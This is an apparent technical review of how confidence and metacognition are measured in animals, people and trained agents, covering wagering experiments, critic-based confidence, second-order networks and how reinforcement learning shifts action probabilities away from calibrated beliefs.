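Confidence reports are well *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For instance, 80% of the decisions to which an agent gives 80% confidence should be right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which applies measures of sensitivity to language models, gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence after every right answer and 99% after every wrong one. These reports separate right from wrong perfectly but are badly calibrated. Conversely, an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find its mistakes.

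The *type-2 AUROC* is a common measure of sensitivity. ("Type 1" refers to the decision, and "type 2" to the judgment about the decision.) It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it separates right decisions from wrong ones perfectly.

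Suppose an agent makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, and has high confidence in 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The rate of high confidence is 0.75 for right decisions and 0.25 for wrong ones, so the type-2 AUROC is (1 + 0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.75. The result is the same whether "high" and "low" stand for 90% and 60% or for 99% and 98%, because type-2 AUROC does not depend on calibration.

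How well confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones depends on how well the subject performs the task. As Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*, someone who guesses at random can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right answers are flukes. A measure called *meta-d′* allows for this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a subject's evidence separates two possible states of the world, relative to the noise in that evidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own decisions would need to produce the observed confidence reports. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means the reports reflect only 70% of the evidence available for the decisions. Servajean and Servajean recommend this approach, but note that recent work has challenged the view that the ratio is fully independent of task performance and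 of a general tendency to report high confidence.

Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty is roughly constant when they explain these measures. If difficulty varies, a subject may get a high score just by recognising hard problems.

### Several kinds of confidence after one trial

A researcher who scores confidence must also decide what counts as success. In Kiani and Shadlen's experiment, correct answers always earned the prize and wrong ones never did, so the probability of being correct equaled the probability of winning. These probabilities differ in the example environment because a good choice there may go unrewarded.

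Take the first trial of an episode, when S2 and S3 are equally likely to be the better state. The agent picks a1, a rare transition takes it to S3, and it gets a reward there. The probability that S3 is the better state is now 0.9, so the agent should pick a2 next. Its confidence in a2 could refer to any of three events:

| Event | How to calculate its probability | Probability | Response to a safe payment of 0.70, with a prize of 1 |
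|---|---|---|---|
| a2 is the better action | The probability that S3 is the better state | 0.90 | Refuse it |
| a2 leads to S3 | The transition probability | 0.75 | Refuse it |
| a2 earns a reward | 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 0.66 | Take it |

A *reward bet* depends on whether a reward follows, a *transition bet* depends on which state comes next, and a third bet depends on which action is better. The third is harder to settle because one reward, or its absence, doesn't show whether the choice was correct, and only the experimenter knows which state is better. A well-informed, risk-neutral agent would refuse the payment in two of these bets and take it in the other.

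Mixing up these events can make good reports look bad. If a researcher reads 0.66 as the agent's confidence that a2 is the better action, the agent will look underconfident, because a2 is the better action in 90% of such cases. An agent can also take the safe payment without doubting its choice. Even an agent certain that a2 is better has only a 0.70 chance of a reward. If the experimenter offered it 0.79 of the prize just after each choice and still let it see the outcome, it should accept every time.

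The timing of the offer also matters, because an agent that gets its offer after a2 has led to S2 or S3 can bet well without knowing where a2 usually leads. At that point, the chance of a reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if a2 led to S3 and 0.18 if it led to S2.

Confidence can also refer to how precise an estimate is. *Confidence phenotypes* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2026) distinguishes *value confidence*, a person's certainty about how much an option is worth, from *decision confidence*, their certainty that they chose the best option. In the example environment, the chance that a2 earns a reward is either 0.70 or 0.30. Before the first trial, the agent's estimate is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. After the reward in S3, it is 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The smaller standard deviation means that value confidence has risen, and it would have risen just as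 much if the evidence had counted against a2.

Comay and colleagues studied people who learned the values of options from rewards. People's confidence in those values matched the precision of an ideal Bayesian learner's estimates, including when rewards varied more for some options than for others. Their confidence in a decision matched the Bayesian probability that it was correct fairly well when they had chosen correctly, but less well when they had not. The fit improved when Comay and colleagues added a term for overall confidence in the values. People may therefore feel surer of a choice partly because they know the options better, even when that knowledge doesn't favour the one they chose.

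The evidence for this last claim is weaker. The study's reviewers pointed out that Comay and colleagues had inferred the influence of value confidence from a model, and that measuring both kinds of confidence in the same people and task would be a more direct test. Both the probability of being correct and overall value confidence also change as people learn, so the extra term might only reflect how long someone has been doing the task.

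### Can animals learn the safe response without judging their chances?

An animal might make safe bets without assessing its own chances of success. The safe response earns rewards, so the animal could learn to give it to hard stimuli as it learns any other response. Researchers who study animals have long debated this simpler explanation.

Hampton discusses a 1995 experiment in which a dolphin pressed one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and hear an easy tone instead. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify. But it had earned fewer rewards with those tones, so it could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it heard them. Hampton adds that the dolphin might have used its own hesitation as a cue, or pressed the third paddle because its tendency to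 press either of the others was weaker.

Better experiments rule out some of these explanations. The monkeys that staked tokens kept betting sensibly when they moved from a perceptual task to a memory task, so they hadn't just learned which stimuli were hard. They bet after answering, so betting wasn't an alternative to answering. But they also took longer over wrong answers, and could have used this delay to decide how much to bet.

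In an earlier experiment by Hampton, monkeys had to accept or decline a memory test before they saw it, so they were unlikely to be using hesitation over the answer as a cue. They declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always declined when there had been no image to remember. They were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had no option to decline. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were assessing their own memories.

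Crystal and Foote disagree, using a model by Smith and colleagues in which each response has a strength and the animal gives the strongest one. The strengths of the ordinary answers fall as a stimulus becomes more ambiguous. The safe response has a constant, fairly low strength, gained from past rewards, so the animal gives it when the other responses are weak. The animal's impression of a stimulus also varies from trial to trial. It gives the safe response more often when the impression is ambiguous, and on those trials it would often have been wrong. The model reproduces the higher accuracy on accepted tests, which researchers had treated as a sign of metacognition. In a memory test, the fading strength of the memory plays the same role as the impression of the stimulus.

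Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, argue that other experiments have answered this kind of objection. In one, monkeys classified displays as sparse or dense and got feedback only after each block of four trials, with all the rewards before all the penalties. This made it very hard to connect a reward with a particular display. The monkeys sometimes opted out of displays they were good at classifying and attempted others they were bad at. Englund and Beran take this as evidence that the monkeys relied on how hard a display seemed rather than on past rewards. In another experiment, monkeys accumulated tokens that a single error would wipe out. When they had more tokens to lose, they cashed out for a wider range of difficult displays.

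Crystal and Foote had already considered the delayed feedback and were not persuaded. The monkeys had learned to classify the displays despite the delay, so the strengths of their answers must still have varied with the display. Their earlier training had also rewarded the joystick movement they used to opt out. The token experiment is also inconclusive, because the strength of the cash-out response could increase with the number of tokens in the bank.

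Researchers mainly dispute whether animals represent their own uncertainty, not whether their safe responses carry information. In Crystal and Foote's account, an animal's choice of the safe response depends on an internal impression that can vary while the stimulus stays the same, and the animal chooses it more often when it is likely to be wrong. Kiani and Shadlen also favour a "low-level explanation" of their monkeys' bets. They suggest that the monkeys could have learned by association to use the activity of the neurons that formed the decision to tell when to take the safe option. A bet can therefore be a good measure of the chance of success even if the animal isn't introspecting.

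An agent that has learned everything from reward must have learned its safe response that way too, but we still need to find out which information the response depends on. Suppose the agent in the example environment can take a safe payment of 0.60 after each choice, and sees the outcome whether or not it takes the payment. It should take the payment on the first trial, when its chance of a reward is 0.50, and refuse it on the second, when the chance is 0.66. An agent could do both just by counting trials. But in 18% of episodes, the first two results point to different states, such as when a reward in S3 precedes one in S2. The odds are then even again, so an agent that keeps track of the evidence should take the payment on the third trial, while an agent that has only learned to refuse it on every trial after the first will refuse it again.

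## Confidence experiments on trained agents

Some researchers offer a trained agent a safe option, as Kiani and Shadlen did with monkeys. Others read a number from inside the network, or attach a second network that rates the first one's decisions. Most of them find higher confidence when a decision is easy or correct, but what this finding means depends on how they measured confidence.

What a confidence report shows depends on whether the agent acts on it, how it was trained, and what the uncertainty is about. An agent that turns down a guaranteed reward has used its confidence to make a choice, whereas a number that only the experimenters see might not affect anything the agent does. If researchers taught the network to report confidence by telling it whether each decision was right, they have shown that a network can learn confidence from such labels, but not that training on reward produces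 it. An agent can also be unsure about a stimulus, such as which way some dots are moving, without being unsure about transitions, meaning where its actions lead.

### Agents that choose the safe option

Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, gave Kiani and Shadlen's task to an actor-critic agent made of two recurrent networks. The decision network receives noisy evidence for "left" and "right" and chooses the actions. The value network, the critic, predicts future reward from the decision network's activity and actions. In the plain version, the agent has to wait for a signal before it answers. It receives a reward of −1 for answering early, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer. The wagering version adds the safe option on half the trials.

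Whether the agent should take the safe option depends on the evidence it received on that trial. To train the agent on correct examples, researchers would have to work out the full probabilistic solution. Song and colleagues instead rewarded the agent's choices. They report that it learned from these rewards alone to base its bets on an internal estimate of the chance that its answer was correct.

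This is the closest artificial counterpart to the monkey experiment, because the agent itself places the bet and learned to do so through reward. The value network, or critic, has no part in the betting. Song and colleagues found that the agent needed it to learn reliably, but not to perform the task afterwards. Any estimate behind the bets must therefore be in the decision network, and it is about the dots.

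*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) applied a related procedure to deep reinforcement learning agents and to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The systems learned to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. They received a reward for a right answer and a punishment for a wrong one, and they could decline to answer. Voudouris and colleagues measured how often the systems declined as similarity varied. The one-page abstract reports "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty, but it gives no architectures, payoffs, controls or numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or whether both kinds of system showed it.

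How often an agent should decline would depend heavily on the payoffs. When declining earns nothing, the previous section's threshold for a risk-neutral agent becomes c / (R + c), where R is the reward for a right answer and c the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and penalty are equal, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that always picks the likelier of two answers has at least a 0.5 chance of being right, so it should never decline, however similar the stimuli are. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 0.75, and a well-informed agent should decline often on hard trials.

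Even if refusals rose steeply with similarity, the agents might only have learned to decline similar pairs, as the dolphin may have learned to avoid certain tones. Comparing accuracy with and without the safe option at the same level of difficulty, as Kiani and Shadlen did, would help rule this out.

Researchers have since tested language models for a causal link between confidence and refusal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence signals control whether models abstain from questions that test their factual recall. It also concludes that the confidence researchers can observe from outside is a noisy and partial readout of the internal states involved. These models are uncertain about facts they have learned, not about the results of actions. (Some language agents also state beliefs while they act, including those in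 *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026).)

### Reading confidence from the critic

An actor-critic agent computes something close to a confidence report even when it isn't offered a bet. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the agent's expected reward after committing to an answer equals the probability that the answer is right. Training pushes the critic's output towards that expected reward.

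Song and colleagues' value network shows how this could work in the dots task. Its output behaved roughly like the absolute value of the accumulated evidence, so strong evidence for either direction gave a high value. This is what one would expect of a good estimate. If L is the log odds that the dots are moving right, an agent that picks the likelier direction is correct with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−|L|))

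This gives 0.88 when L is 2 or −2, and 0.5 when L is 0.

Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, compared a critic's output directly with human confidence. Their agents watched small, grainy videos of dots, with between 0% and 100% of the dots moving together. A convolutional layer processed the images, and a recurrent layer of 128 units combined information over time and fed separate actor and critic outputs. Wispinski and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and then froze the weights. A correct response earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When the dots had no overall direction, the agents were rewarded at random half the time.

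For the comparison with people, ten agents controlled the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm and touched a target on the left or right. Thirteen people did a similar task with their own arms. After each decision, the human participants rated their confidence by touching a point on a line from 0% to 100%, and they got no feedback on whether they were right. Wispinski and colleagues couldn't ask the agents for a rating, so they instead used the critic's output on the last step before the simulated finger reached a target.

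The timing mattered because a critic estimates the value of a state, V(s), and before the agent has decided, that value averages over the answers it might still give. By the last step, the finger's position shows which answer the agent is giving. The network receives that position as an input, so the critic can estimate the chance that this answer is right.

Wispinski and colleagues report that the critic's output closely matched the pattern of human confidence, which was higher on easier trials. They show this in a pair of graphs rather than with a statistical test. An accurate critic's output should rise with the strength of the motion, because the average reward is about 0.5 when reward is random and close to 1 when the motion is obvious. The result is good evidence that the critic learned to predict reward, and that predicting reward involves something like confidence.

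A stronger test would hold difficulty constant and measure the type-2 AUROC of the critic's output. Another stronger test would check the output's calibration. A match with human ratings wouldn't show that the output is well calibrated, since people's ratings may be badly calibrated too.

The study's controls mostly test how the agents reached their decisions. Agents that answered with a simulated eye movement were right 93.3% of the time, while a hand-built model that used a single time step of motion could reach at most 80.3%. Agents trained on noise-free motion did no better than that limit on average. Agents without a recurrent layer beat it, but their activity suggested that they waited for one strong sample instead of adding up weaker ones. These comparisons make it likely that the standard agents accumulated evidence and so had a basis for a graded estimate of success, but they don't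 show that any agent acted on the critic's estimate.

### How a critic can catch an actor's mistake

It may seem odd that a critic could detect an actor's wrong choice when both had the same evidence. *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines* (Schaeffer, 2021) raises the same puzzle about people. In a pooled analysis of experiments, about half the participants had a meta-d′ above their d′, meaning they judged their decisions better than the evidence behind those decisions should have allowed. If they had extra information, it is unclear why they didn't use it to decide.

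Schaeffer proposed that the two abilities come from different learning methods rather than different information. Judging a given action is easier than finding the best one, so a critic can learn faster than an actor. In Schaeffer's "Metacognitive Actor Critic", the actor proposes an action, the critic estimates its value, and the actor can use that estimate to propose another. If time runs out, the agent may act on a proposal that its critic has judged poor.

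The critic makes this judgment by comparing Q(s, a), the value of the chosen action, with V(s), the average value of the actor's choices in that state. If there are two actions, a and b, and the actor picks a with probability π, then

V(s) = πQ(s, a) + (1 − π)Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) − V(s) = (1 − π)[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Suppose the actor picks "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with probability 0.1, but the critic's estimated chance of a reward is 0.3 for "left" and 0.7 for "right". V(s) is then 0.34. If the actor picks "left", the critic's estimate for that action minus V(s) is −0.04, and the negative value indicates a probable mistake.

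To test this, Schaeffer trained an agent to decide which of two streams of noisy numbers had an average above zero. Three separate recurrent networks produced the policy, V and Q. The agent had time for only one action, and no new evidence arrived after the stimulus. Schaeffer adjusted the difficulty until the actor was right on 69% of trials, then counted every negative value of Q − V as a detected error. The critic detected 48% of the actor's errors, and 62.6% of the choices it flagged were wrong.

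These figures imply that the actor was not using information that could have improved its choices. The critic flagged 15% of all trials correctly and 9.2% incorrectly. Because there were only two possible answers, reversing every flagged choice would have raised accuracy from 69% to about 75%. The actor had also chosen many of the wrong actions with a probability above 90%, so random sampling doesn't explain those errors. Schaeffer took this as a sign that the critic had learned things the actor had not. With more training, the actor might catch up, and this kind of error detection would become rarer.

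Schaeffer also used Q − V as the agent's level of confidence, which works less well. If the critic estimates a 0.95 chance of reward for "left" and 0.05 for "right", and the actor picks "left" with probability 0.6, then Q − V for "left" is 0.36. If the actor picks "left" with probability 0.99, Q − V falls to 0.009, even though the choice is just as likely to be right. Separately trained networks for Q and V won't match these values exactly. The sign of Q − V can identify mistakes, but Q alone is a better estimate of the probability of success.

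Schaeffer's agent didn't choose how to bet, and no reward depended on its confidence. As in Wispinski and colleagues' experiment, the confidence was about a stimulus and came from networks that had learned to predict reward.

### Second-order networks that place wagers

Another approach uses a separate *second-order network* to rate decisions. In 2010, Antoine Pasquali and colleagues used such networks to simulate blindsight, in which people can respond correctly to things they are not aware of seeing, and artificial-grammar learning, in which people learn to recognise letter strings that follow hidden rules. In *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (2025), Vargas Mazuera rebuilt these simulations and extended the design to reinforcement learning.

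In the simulations, the first network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. The second-order network receives the difference between that input and output, and passes it to two wagering units, one for a high wager and one for a low wager. This difference is very helpful because it is close to a direct measure of the first network's error.

The blindsight simulation used 400 patterns, some containing only noise and the others containing noise plus a stimulus that activated one unit. In the grammar simulation, the first network learned strings from one grammar for either 3 or 12 rounds of training, to imitate low and high awareness of the rules. It was then tested on a mixture of strings from two grammars. In both simulations, the second-order network learned to wager from labels, with a loss that penalised wrong wagers, rather than from winning or losing a staked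 reward.

Vargas Mazuera also added a "cascade", which builds up the first network's activity gradually over 50 steps. In the blindsight simulation, the combined system did much better than a plain network, with a z-score of 9.01 across 500 random starting points. But adding the cascade without the second-order network produced a similar improvement. Vargas Mazuera suggests that the cascade caused most of the gain in this simple task. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that learning to wager made the first network better at detecting stimuli.

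The reinforcement learning agents faced harder tasks. Some played simplified Atari games with a deep Q-network, which stores action values in a neural network, and others played games with several agents at once. Each had a small second-order network that added only about 2% to its parameters. The correct wager was "high" if the latest reward was above a running average of rewards and "low" otherwise:

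new average = 0.45 × latest reward + 0.55 × old average

If the old average is 0.2 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the new average is 0.56, so the label is "high". If it receives 0, the new average is 0.11, so the label is "low". In a game where every reward is 0 or 1, the label almost always indicates whether the latest reward was 1.

A wager trained in this way predicts whether an action brings immediate reward, not whether the action was good. In the game Breakout, an agent moves a paddle to hit a ball. Moving the paddle into place may be an excellent decision, but it brings no reward at that moment, so the label is "low". The second-order network's only input is the difference between the game screen and the main network's reconstruction of it, so it doesn't receive the chosen action.

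Vargas Mazuera judged these agents by their scores, using three random starting points for each setting. Combining a second-order network with a cascade raised scores in some single-player games, especially those with many moving obstacles, but results in games with several agents were inconsistent. A higher score might mean that learning to wager gave the main network more useful features, but it can't show that the wagers were accurate or that the agent used them when it acted.

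### Removing an agent's self-model

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) asked whether an agent could lose its confidence and still do its task. The agent moved around a small grid world, saw one of two cues through noise, and went to one of two places to show which cue it had seen. On half the trials, it then reported its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won 1 if the answer was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. Anything lower counted as opting out and earned nothing.

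The agent had a recurrent network and a "workspace" of four memory slots that held information about the cue. It also had a *self-model*, which received a summary of the workspace, the recurrent activity, the agent's preferences among actions and two measures of uncertainty. The self-model turned these 89 numbers into another summary. In this experiment, the part that chose actions read from the workspace, while the part that reported confidence read only from the self-model.

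Although the task has rewards, Phua didn't use them to train the agent. It learned its actions by imitating a program that knew the solution, over 4,000 episodes. It learned confidence from labels that marked whether the decision it was about to make was correct. If a decision is right with probability q and the agent reports confidence c, the average loss in this kind of training is

−q log c − (1 − q) log(1 − c)

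which is smallest when c = q. The training therefore pushes confidence towards the true probability of being right.

The betting rule would have put much weaker pressure on the agent. As with the win-or-lose stakes in the previous section, betting is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.5, which is nearly always true for an agent that picks the likelier of two cues. Such an agent could earn the most reward possible by betting every time. In one set of tests, the intact agent opted out only about 4% of the time.

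After training, Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros and tested the same agents again. Across 20 trained agents, accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. The type-2 AUROC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect responses, fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance level. Phua compares this to blindsight, but stresses that the agents are not conscious.

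Much of this result follows from how Phua connected the parts. The confidence output had no other source of information, so without the self-model it gave nearly the same number, about 0.54, on every trial. The part that chose actions didn't read from the self-model, so removing the self-model could hardly have affected accuracy. The experiment confirms that an agent can have separate routes for decisions and confidence, but it doesn't show that an agent trained in the usual way would develop them.

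In additional controls, replacing the self-model's output with noise or shuffling it also reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, so the confidence output depended on the information in the summary, not just on the presence of activity. When Phua emptied the workspace but left the self-model in place, the AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.86 for the intact agents when averaged in the same way. The self-model couldn't judge a decision about a cue without information about that cue. In one agent whose workspace carried no information about whether its decisions were correct, confidence was uninformative even with the self-model intact.

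### Why these results don't reveal a transition model

The experiments differ in where the confidence came from and how researchers trained it, but none of them measured an agent's uncertainty about where an action would lead.

| Experiment | Who produced the report? | What trained it? | What was uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The agent, by betting | Reward from the bets | The direction of the dots |
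| Voudouris and colleagues | The agent, by declining to answer | Rewards and punishments | Which of two stimuli was which |
| Wispinski and colleagues | Experimenters, from the critic | Learning to predict reward | The direction of the dots |
| Schaeffer | The experimenter, from Q − V | Learning to predict reward | Which stream carried the signal |
| Vargas Mazuera, simulations | A second-order network | Labels for the correct wager | A pattern or a string of letters |
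| Vargas Mazuera, games | A second-order network | Labels based on recent rewards | Whether a reward had just arrived |
| Phua | The agent's confidence output | Labels for correct decisions | Which cue had appeared |

In the perceptual tasks, an agent's answer doesn't change the fact it is about. Answering "left" has no effect on which way the dots were moving. The answer settles the reward and ends the trial, so for a reward of 1 the value of the answer is simply

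Q(s, left) = P(the dots are moving left | the evidence so far)

The general formula for Q also contains a sum over next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. That sum is zero here because nothing after the answer affects the reward. Two agents with equally good evidence about the dots should therefore place the same bets, even if one has an excellent transition model of another environment and the other has none.

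The better results support a claim about beliefs. If an agent's confidence separates right from wrong answers to equally difficult questions, the agent must encode something about how strong its evidence was on each trial. If it also takes a safe option when that evidence is weak, it uses this information to choose. Such information could count as a world model only in Li and colleagues' looser sense, as could the belief about which state is better in the example environment.

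Some of the agents did have tasks in which predicting transitions would help. Wispinski and colleagues' agents had to learn how forces at the shoulder and elbow would move the arm, and they may well have learned a model of it. But we can't tell from the critic's output on the last step, because the movement was almost over and the network received the finger's position directly. The agents that played Breakout would have benefited from predicting where the ball was going, but their wagers were about rewards.

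Zhang, Cheng and Yang (2020), in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, came closer to combining the two methods. They trained recurrent networks of the same design on four tasks, including post-decision wagering and a two-step task. Each network learned only one task, so none placed bets within the two-step task. The networks learned to predict the next event in recorded sequences of stimuli, actions and rewards, rather than learning by reinforcement. Their predictions of the next action served as their choices.

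This training gives a network an output that predicts the next stimulus, which in a two-step task includes the second-stage state. Zhang and colleagues trained the outputs to minimise squared error. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this error is smallest on average when the output equals the event's probability. A well-trained network's output for each second-stage state should therefore roughly match how often that state followed the chosen action in the training data. That would be a report about transitions, but the network would have learned to make it because it was trained to predict the next stimulus. An agent trained only on reward has no such training, so these networks can't show whether it would learn the transition probabilities on its own.

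## Action probabilities and beliefs

Many trained agents give every available action a probability and then choose at random according to those probabilities. Training shapes the probabilities to earn reward, and an agent can often earn more when they don't match its beliefs. So although the probabilities look like confidence reports, an agent that picks an action 90% of the time isn't necessarily 90% sure that the action is right.

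### Two meanings of a calibrated policy

A policy could be called "calibrated" if its action probabilities match the chance that each action is best. An agent that believes with probability 0.9 that a2 is the better action would then choose a2 90% of the time. Thompson sampling, one of the hand-designed algorithms that Wang and colleagues compared with their network, works this way.

"Calibrated" could also mean that an agent's choices respond correctly to expected reward. Such an agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it takes a safe payment only when the payment is worth more than the gamble.

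An agent can't both match its action probabilities to its beliefs and maximise reward unless it is certain or indifferent. After one reward in S3 in the example environment, the belief that a2 is better is 0.9, and the values of a2 and a1 are 0.66 and 0.34. An agent that matches its action probabilities to its belief earns 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.628 on the next trial, whereas one that always picks a2 earns 0.66. Trying a1 occasionally wouldn't make up for the loss, because a result in S2 is only as informative about which state is better as a result in S3. Training on reward alone therefore favours choosing a2 every time, even though the correct belief is still 0.9.

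### What the temperature adds

Agents that choose at random often use the softmax rule from the two-step simulations. It can be written with a *temperature* τ, which is 1/β in the earlier notation:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ)

With values of 0.66 and 0.34, the agent picks a2 with probability 0.96 when τ is 0.1 and 0.65 when τ is 0.5. Its belief that a2 is better is 0.9 in both cases. (The 0.65 is close to a2's chance of earning a reward, but only by coincidence.)

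Setting τ to about 0.146 makes the action probability 0.90, which matches the belief. But a second reward in S3 raises the belief to 0.99 and the action probability only to 0.94. Further evidence would hardly change the action probability, because the two action values can never differ by more than 0.40.

The temperature often comes from the training objective. Many algorithms reward an agent for the *entropy* of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, so that it keeps exploring. For a single decision, the agent then maximises

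Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a)

and the softmax rule is the solution. With τ at 0.5, always choosing a2 scores 0.66, choosing at random scores 0.85, and the softmax policy scores 0.87. An agent trained in this way chooses a1 about a third of the time because the objective pays for variety. That tells us nothing about how much it doubts a2.

### Confidence as the probability of acting optimally

*A Unifying Normative Framework of Decision Confidence* (Johnson, Buice and Khalvati, 2024) proposes a way to connect the two kinds of number. It defines confidence in a decision as the probability of having acted optimally, and relates that probability to the same entropy objective.

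Johnson and colleagues motivate this with a thought experiment. Someone judges whether a striped patch tilts left or right, and a correct "left" pays ten times as much as a correct "right". The person thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the patch tilts right but answers "left", because the expected reward is higher (0.3 × 10 = 3, versus 0.7 × 1 = 0.7). Their confidence that "left" is correct is only 0.3, but they may be fairly sure that answering "left" was a good decision. If "optimal" just means the highest expected reward, their confidence that "left" was optimal should be 1, as it should be on trials where they think the patch tilts left. Johnson and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose a softer measure.

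Their measure gives each action a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal. The probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the action's expected reward, shifted so that it is never positive. Over a sequence of actions these probabilities multiply, so the rewards add up. They then look for the policy whose sequences come closest to the ones this definition makes more probable, and find that it maximises expected reward plus entropy.

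This is a known way of treating planning as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the two are exactly equivalent if the environment is deterministic. If chance plays a part, reward maximisation with entropy corresponds to variational inference, an approximate method. In Johnson and colleagues' derivation, the approximation keeps the environment's transition probabilities fixed and varies only the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that the soft version becomes ordinary reward maximisation as the temperature approaches zero, and notes that "inference" here means a computation, not statistical inference.

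That last point makes it harder to interpret the result as confidence. For two options, Johnson and colleagues' measure is a softmax of expected rewards. In the example environment, the measure is 0.58 for a2, although a2 is the better action with probability 0.9 and certainly has the higher expected reward. Doubling every reward would raise the measure to 0.65 without any change in the evidence. They mention a scaling parameter that could absorb such changes, but they left it out because it didn't improve their fits. Without an independent way to set the scale, it is hard to say what frequency the measure should match.

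In their proposed model, people choose strictly optimally given their beliefs and use the soft standard only when judging decisions afterward. An agent's action probabilities therefore wouldn't reveal its confidence even if the model were right.

The evidence from people is mixed. Johnson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten people judged the tilt of a patch and reported high or low confidence, with different payoffs for the two directions. Their measure fitted five of the ten better than confidence in the perceived direction did, even though the instructions had asked for confidence in the direction. It fitted some of the others poorly. One person reported high confidence on 22% of trials with unequal payoffs, where the model predicted 62%. In a second experiment, 33 people chose between foods they had rated, and the measure did better than a simple ratio of expected values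 for 21 of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding confidence reports to the two-step task, because their measure can apply to a whole sequence of actions.

### What reinforcement learning does to matched probabilities

To see what training does to action probabilities, a researcher needs to know what the agent ought to believe. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game where they could calculate this exactly. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the agent has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a small share of games the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. When a tool fails, the game prints "nothing", so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

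If a share ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν at 0.05, the probability that the hammer is the right tool is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent has only one attempt left, it should switch to the hammer once this probability passes 44%. The threshold is below 50% because the key sometimes fails even on a normal lock. At 47%, for example, the key is more likely to be the right tool, but the hammer is more likely to open the lock.

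Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, played by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with exactly the probability that the lock had changed. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. At each stage they measured how much probability the models gave each tool.

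| Share of locks that change | Failures so far | Probability that the lock has changed | Model's share on the hammer before reinforcement learning | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models were almost perfectly calibrated in the sense of matching. Afterwards they weren't, but they were better at the game, having closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues write that the reward does not encourage calibrated beliefs.

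The models were imitating a player programmed to express its beliefs as action probabilities, so the good match at the start doesn't show that networks do this naturally. If the player had always made the better bet, a perfect imitator would have put nearly 0% or 100% on the hammer, and its choices wouldn't have revealed the 57%. When the mismatch appeared later, the models may still have encoded the correct probability while choosing more decisively. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues didn't examine the networks' activity, so the mismatch doesn't show that the models lost their beliefs.

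Action probabilities can also be low for a reason unrelated to the evidence. In other runs, most of the training games came from a player that switched too late. When the timely switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so it can't make the hammer more likely unless at least one attempt uses it and wins. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The probability that the lock had changed was the same throughout, so an agent's low probability of using the hammer could come from a lack of successful attempts with it in training.

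The models had at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested only one family of reinforcement learning algorithms on one kind of conflict. They also tried a public model with 7 billion parameters, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough to train further. Their results show that reward can move action probabilities away from correct beliefs, but how far it does so in large models is unknown.

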